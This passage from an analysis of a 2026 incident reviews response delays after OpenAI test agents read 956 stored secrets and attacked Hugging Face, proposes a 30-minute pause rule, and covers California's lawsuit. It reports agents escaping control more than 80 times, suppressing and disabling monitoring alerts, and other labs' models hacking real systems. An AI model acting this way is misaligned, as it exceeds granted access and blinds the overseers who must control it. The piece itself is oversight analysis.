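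A faster pause on 19 July might have prevented agents from reading 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. The agents were reading the secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. The two limits would have required a pause by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

The responders first had to work out which evaluation had caused the alert. To meet the deadline, they might have had to pause many unrelated experiments. OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt evaluations by type, and a system to end an evaluation automatically if the staff it pages don't respond. Finding every copy of a model can also take time. On 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. It then found another copy running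 and stopped it on 29 July.

False alarms may make the rule harder to keep. Suppose a lab receives ten severe alerts a week, of which two are real, and its staff can rule out five of the eight false ones within 30 minutes. They will pause five experiments, three of them unnecessarily. If researchers complain about those three, staff may start accepting weaker evidence that an alert is false, much as Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed flags on training environments. An independent reviewer could recheck a sample of the dismissed alerts every month.

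The rule also depends on alerts reaching people, because an alert that nobody receives doesn't start the 30-minute clock. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's attorney general has noted that OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's August plans included automated tests of its security controls, and those tests would need to check that an alarm still reaches a person.

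OpenAI has promised rules on who can approve a restart, isolate systems and notify outsiders. The rules on restarts could matter as much as the 30-minute rule, because the evaluations in July restarted too soon. The company said its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the remedies. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. In August, OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early warnings.

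### California's lawsuit

OpenAI may have had few legal duties to report the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the European Union's rules on reporting serious incidents apply once a company puts a model on the market. The model mainly responsible for the attack was for internal research only. California has instead used general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

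On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, failed to follow its own internal policies, and had a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

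The complaint's opening allegations concern safeguards, monitoring and culture, not whether OpenAI had too few safety staff or had them report to the wrong people. But the claim about internal policies is relevant to how a lab should organise safety work. If staff broke an OpenAI rule requiring them to stop the evaluation in June, writing more rules would not be enough. If OpenAI had no such rule, the 30-minute limit may fill that gap.

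"Ignored" and "missed" also describe different failures. Someone who ignores a warning has received it, so the remedy is to change what that person must do or whom they answer to, whereas a missed warning may never have reached them. If the case produces internal messages from May and June, they could show which happened and whether managers were worried about delaying a model.

The complaint says OpenAI has admitted to state investigators that agents escaped its control more than 80 times in tests. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The larger figure comes from the company's own reports and doesn't mean its agents carried out 80 attacks. A lab that records minor escapes will also have a higher count than one that doesn't look for them. But if OpenAI's staff knew about many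 of the incidents before July, it would be harder to call the Hugging Face attack a surprise.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, which would mean little to a company of OpenAI's size. The court might count violations differently, for example one per misleading statement. An order that set out when OpenAI must stop an evaluation would probably affect its staff more than the penalties would.

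The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told investigators. Bonta's office says it doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the office and made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem since July.

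CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that Pusateri also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. By late August, Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed similar failures, in which their models hacked real systems during testing. But this doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack, when at least some of its staff had seen what the agents were doing.
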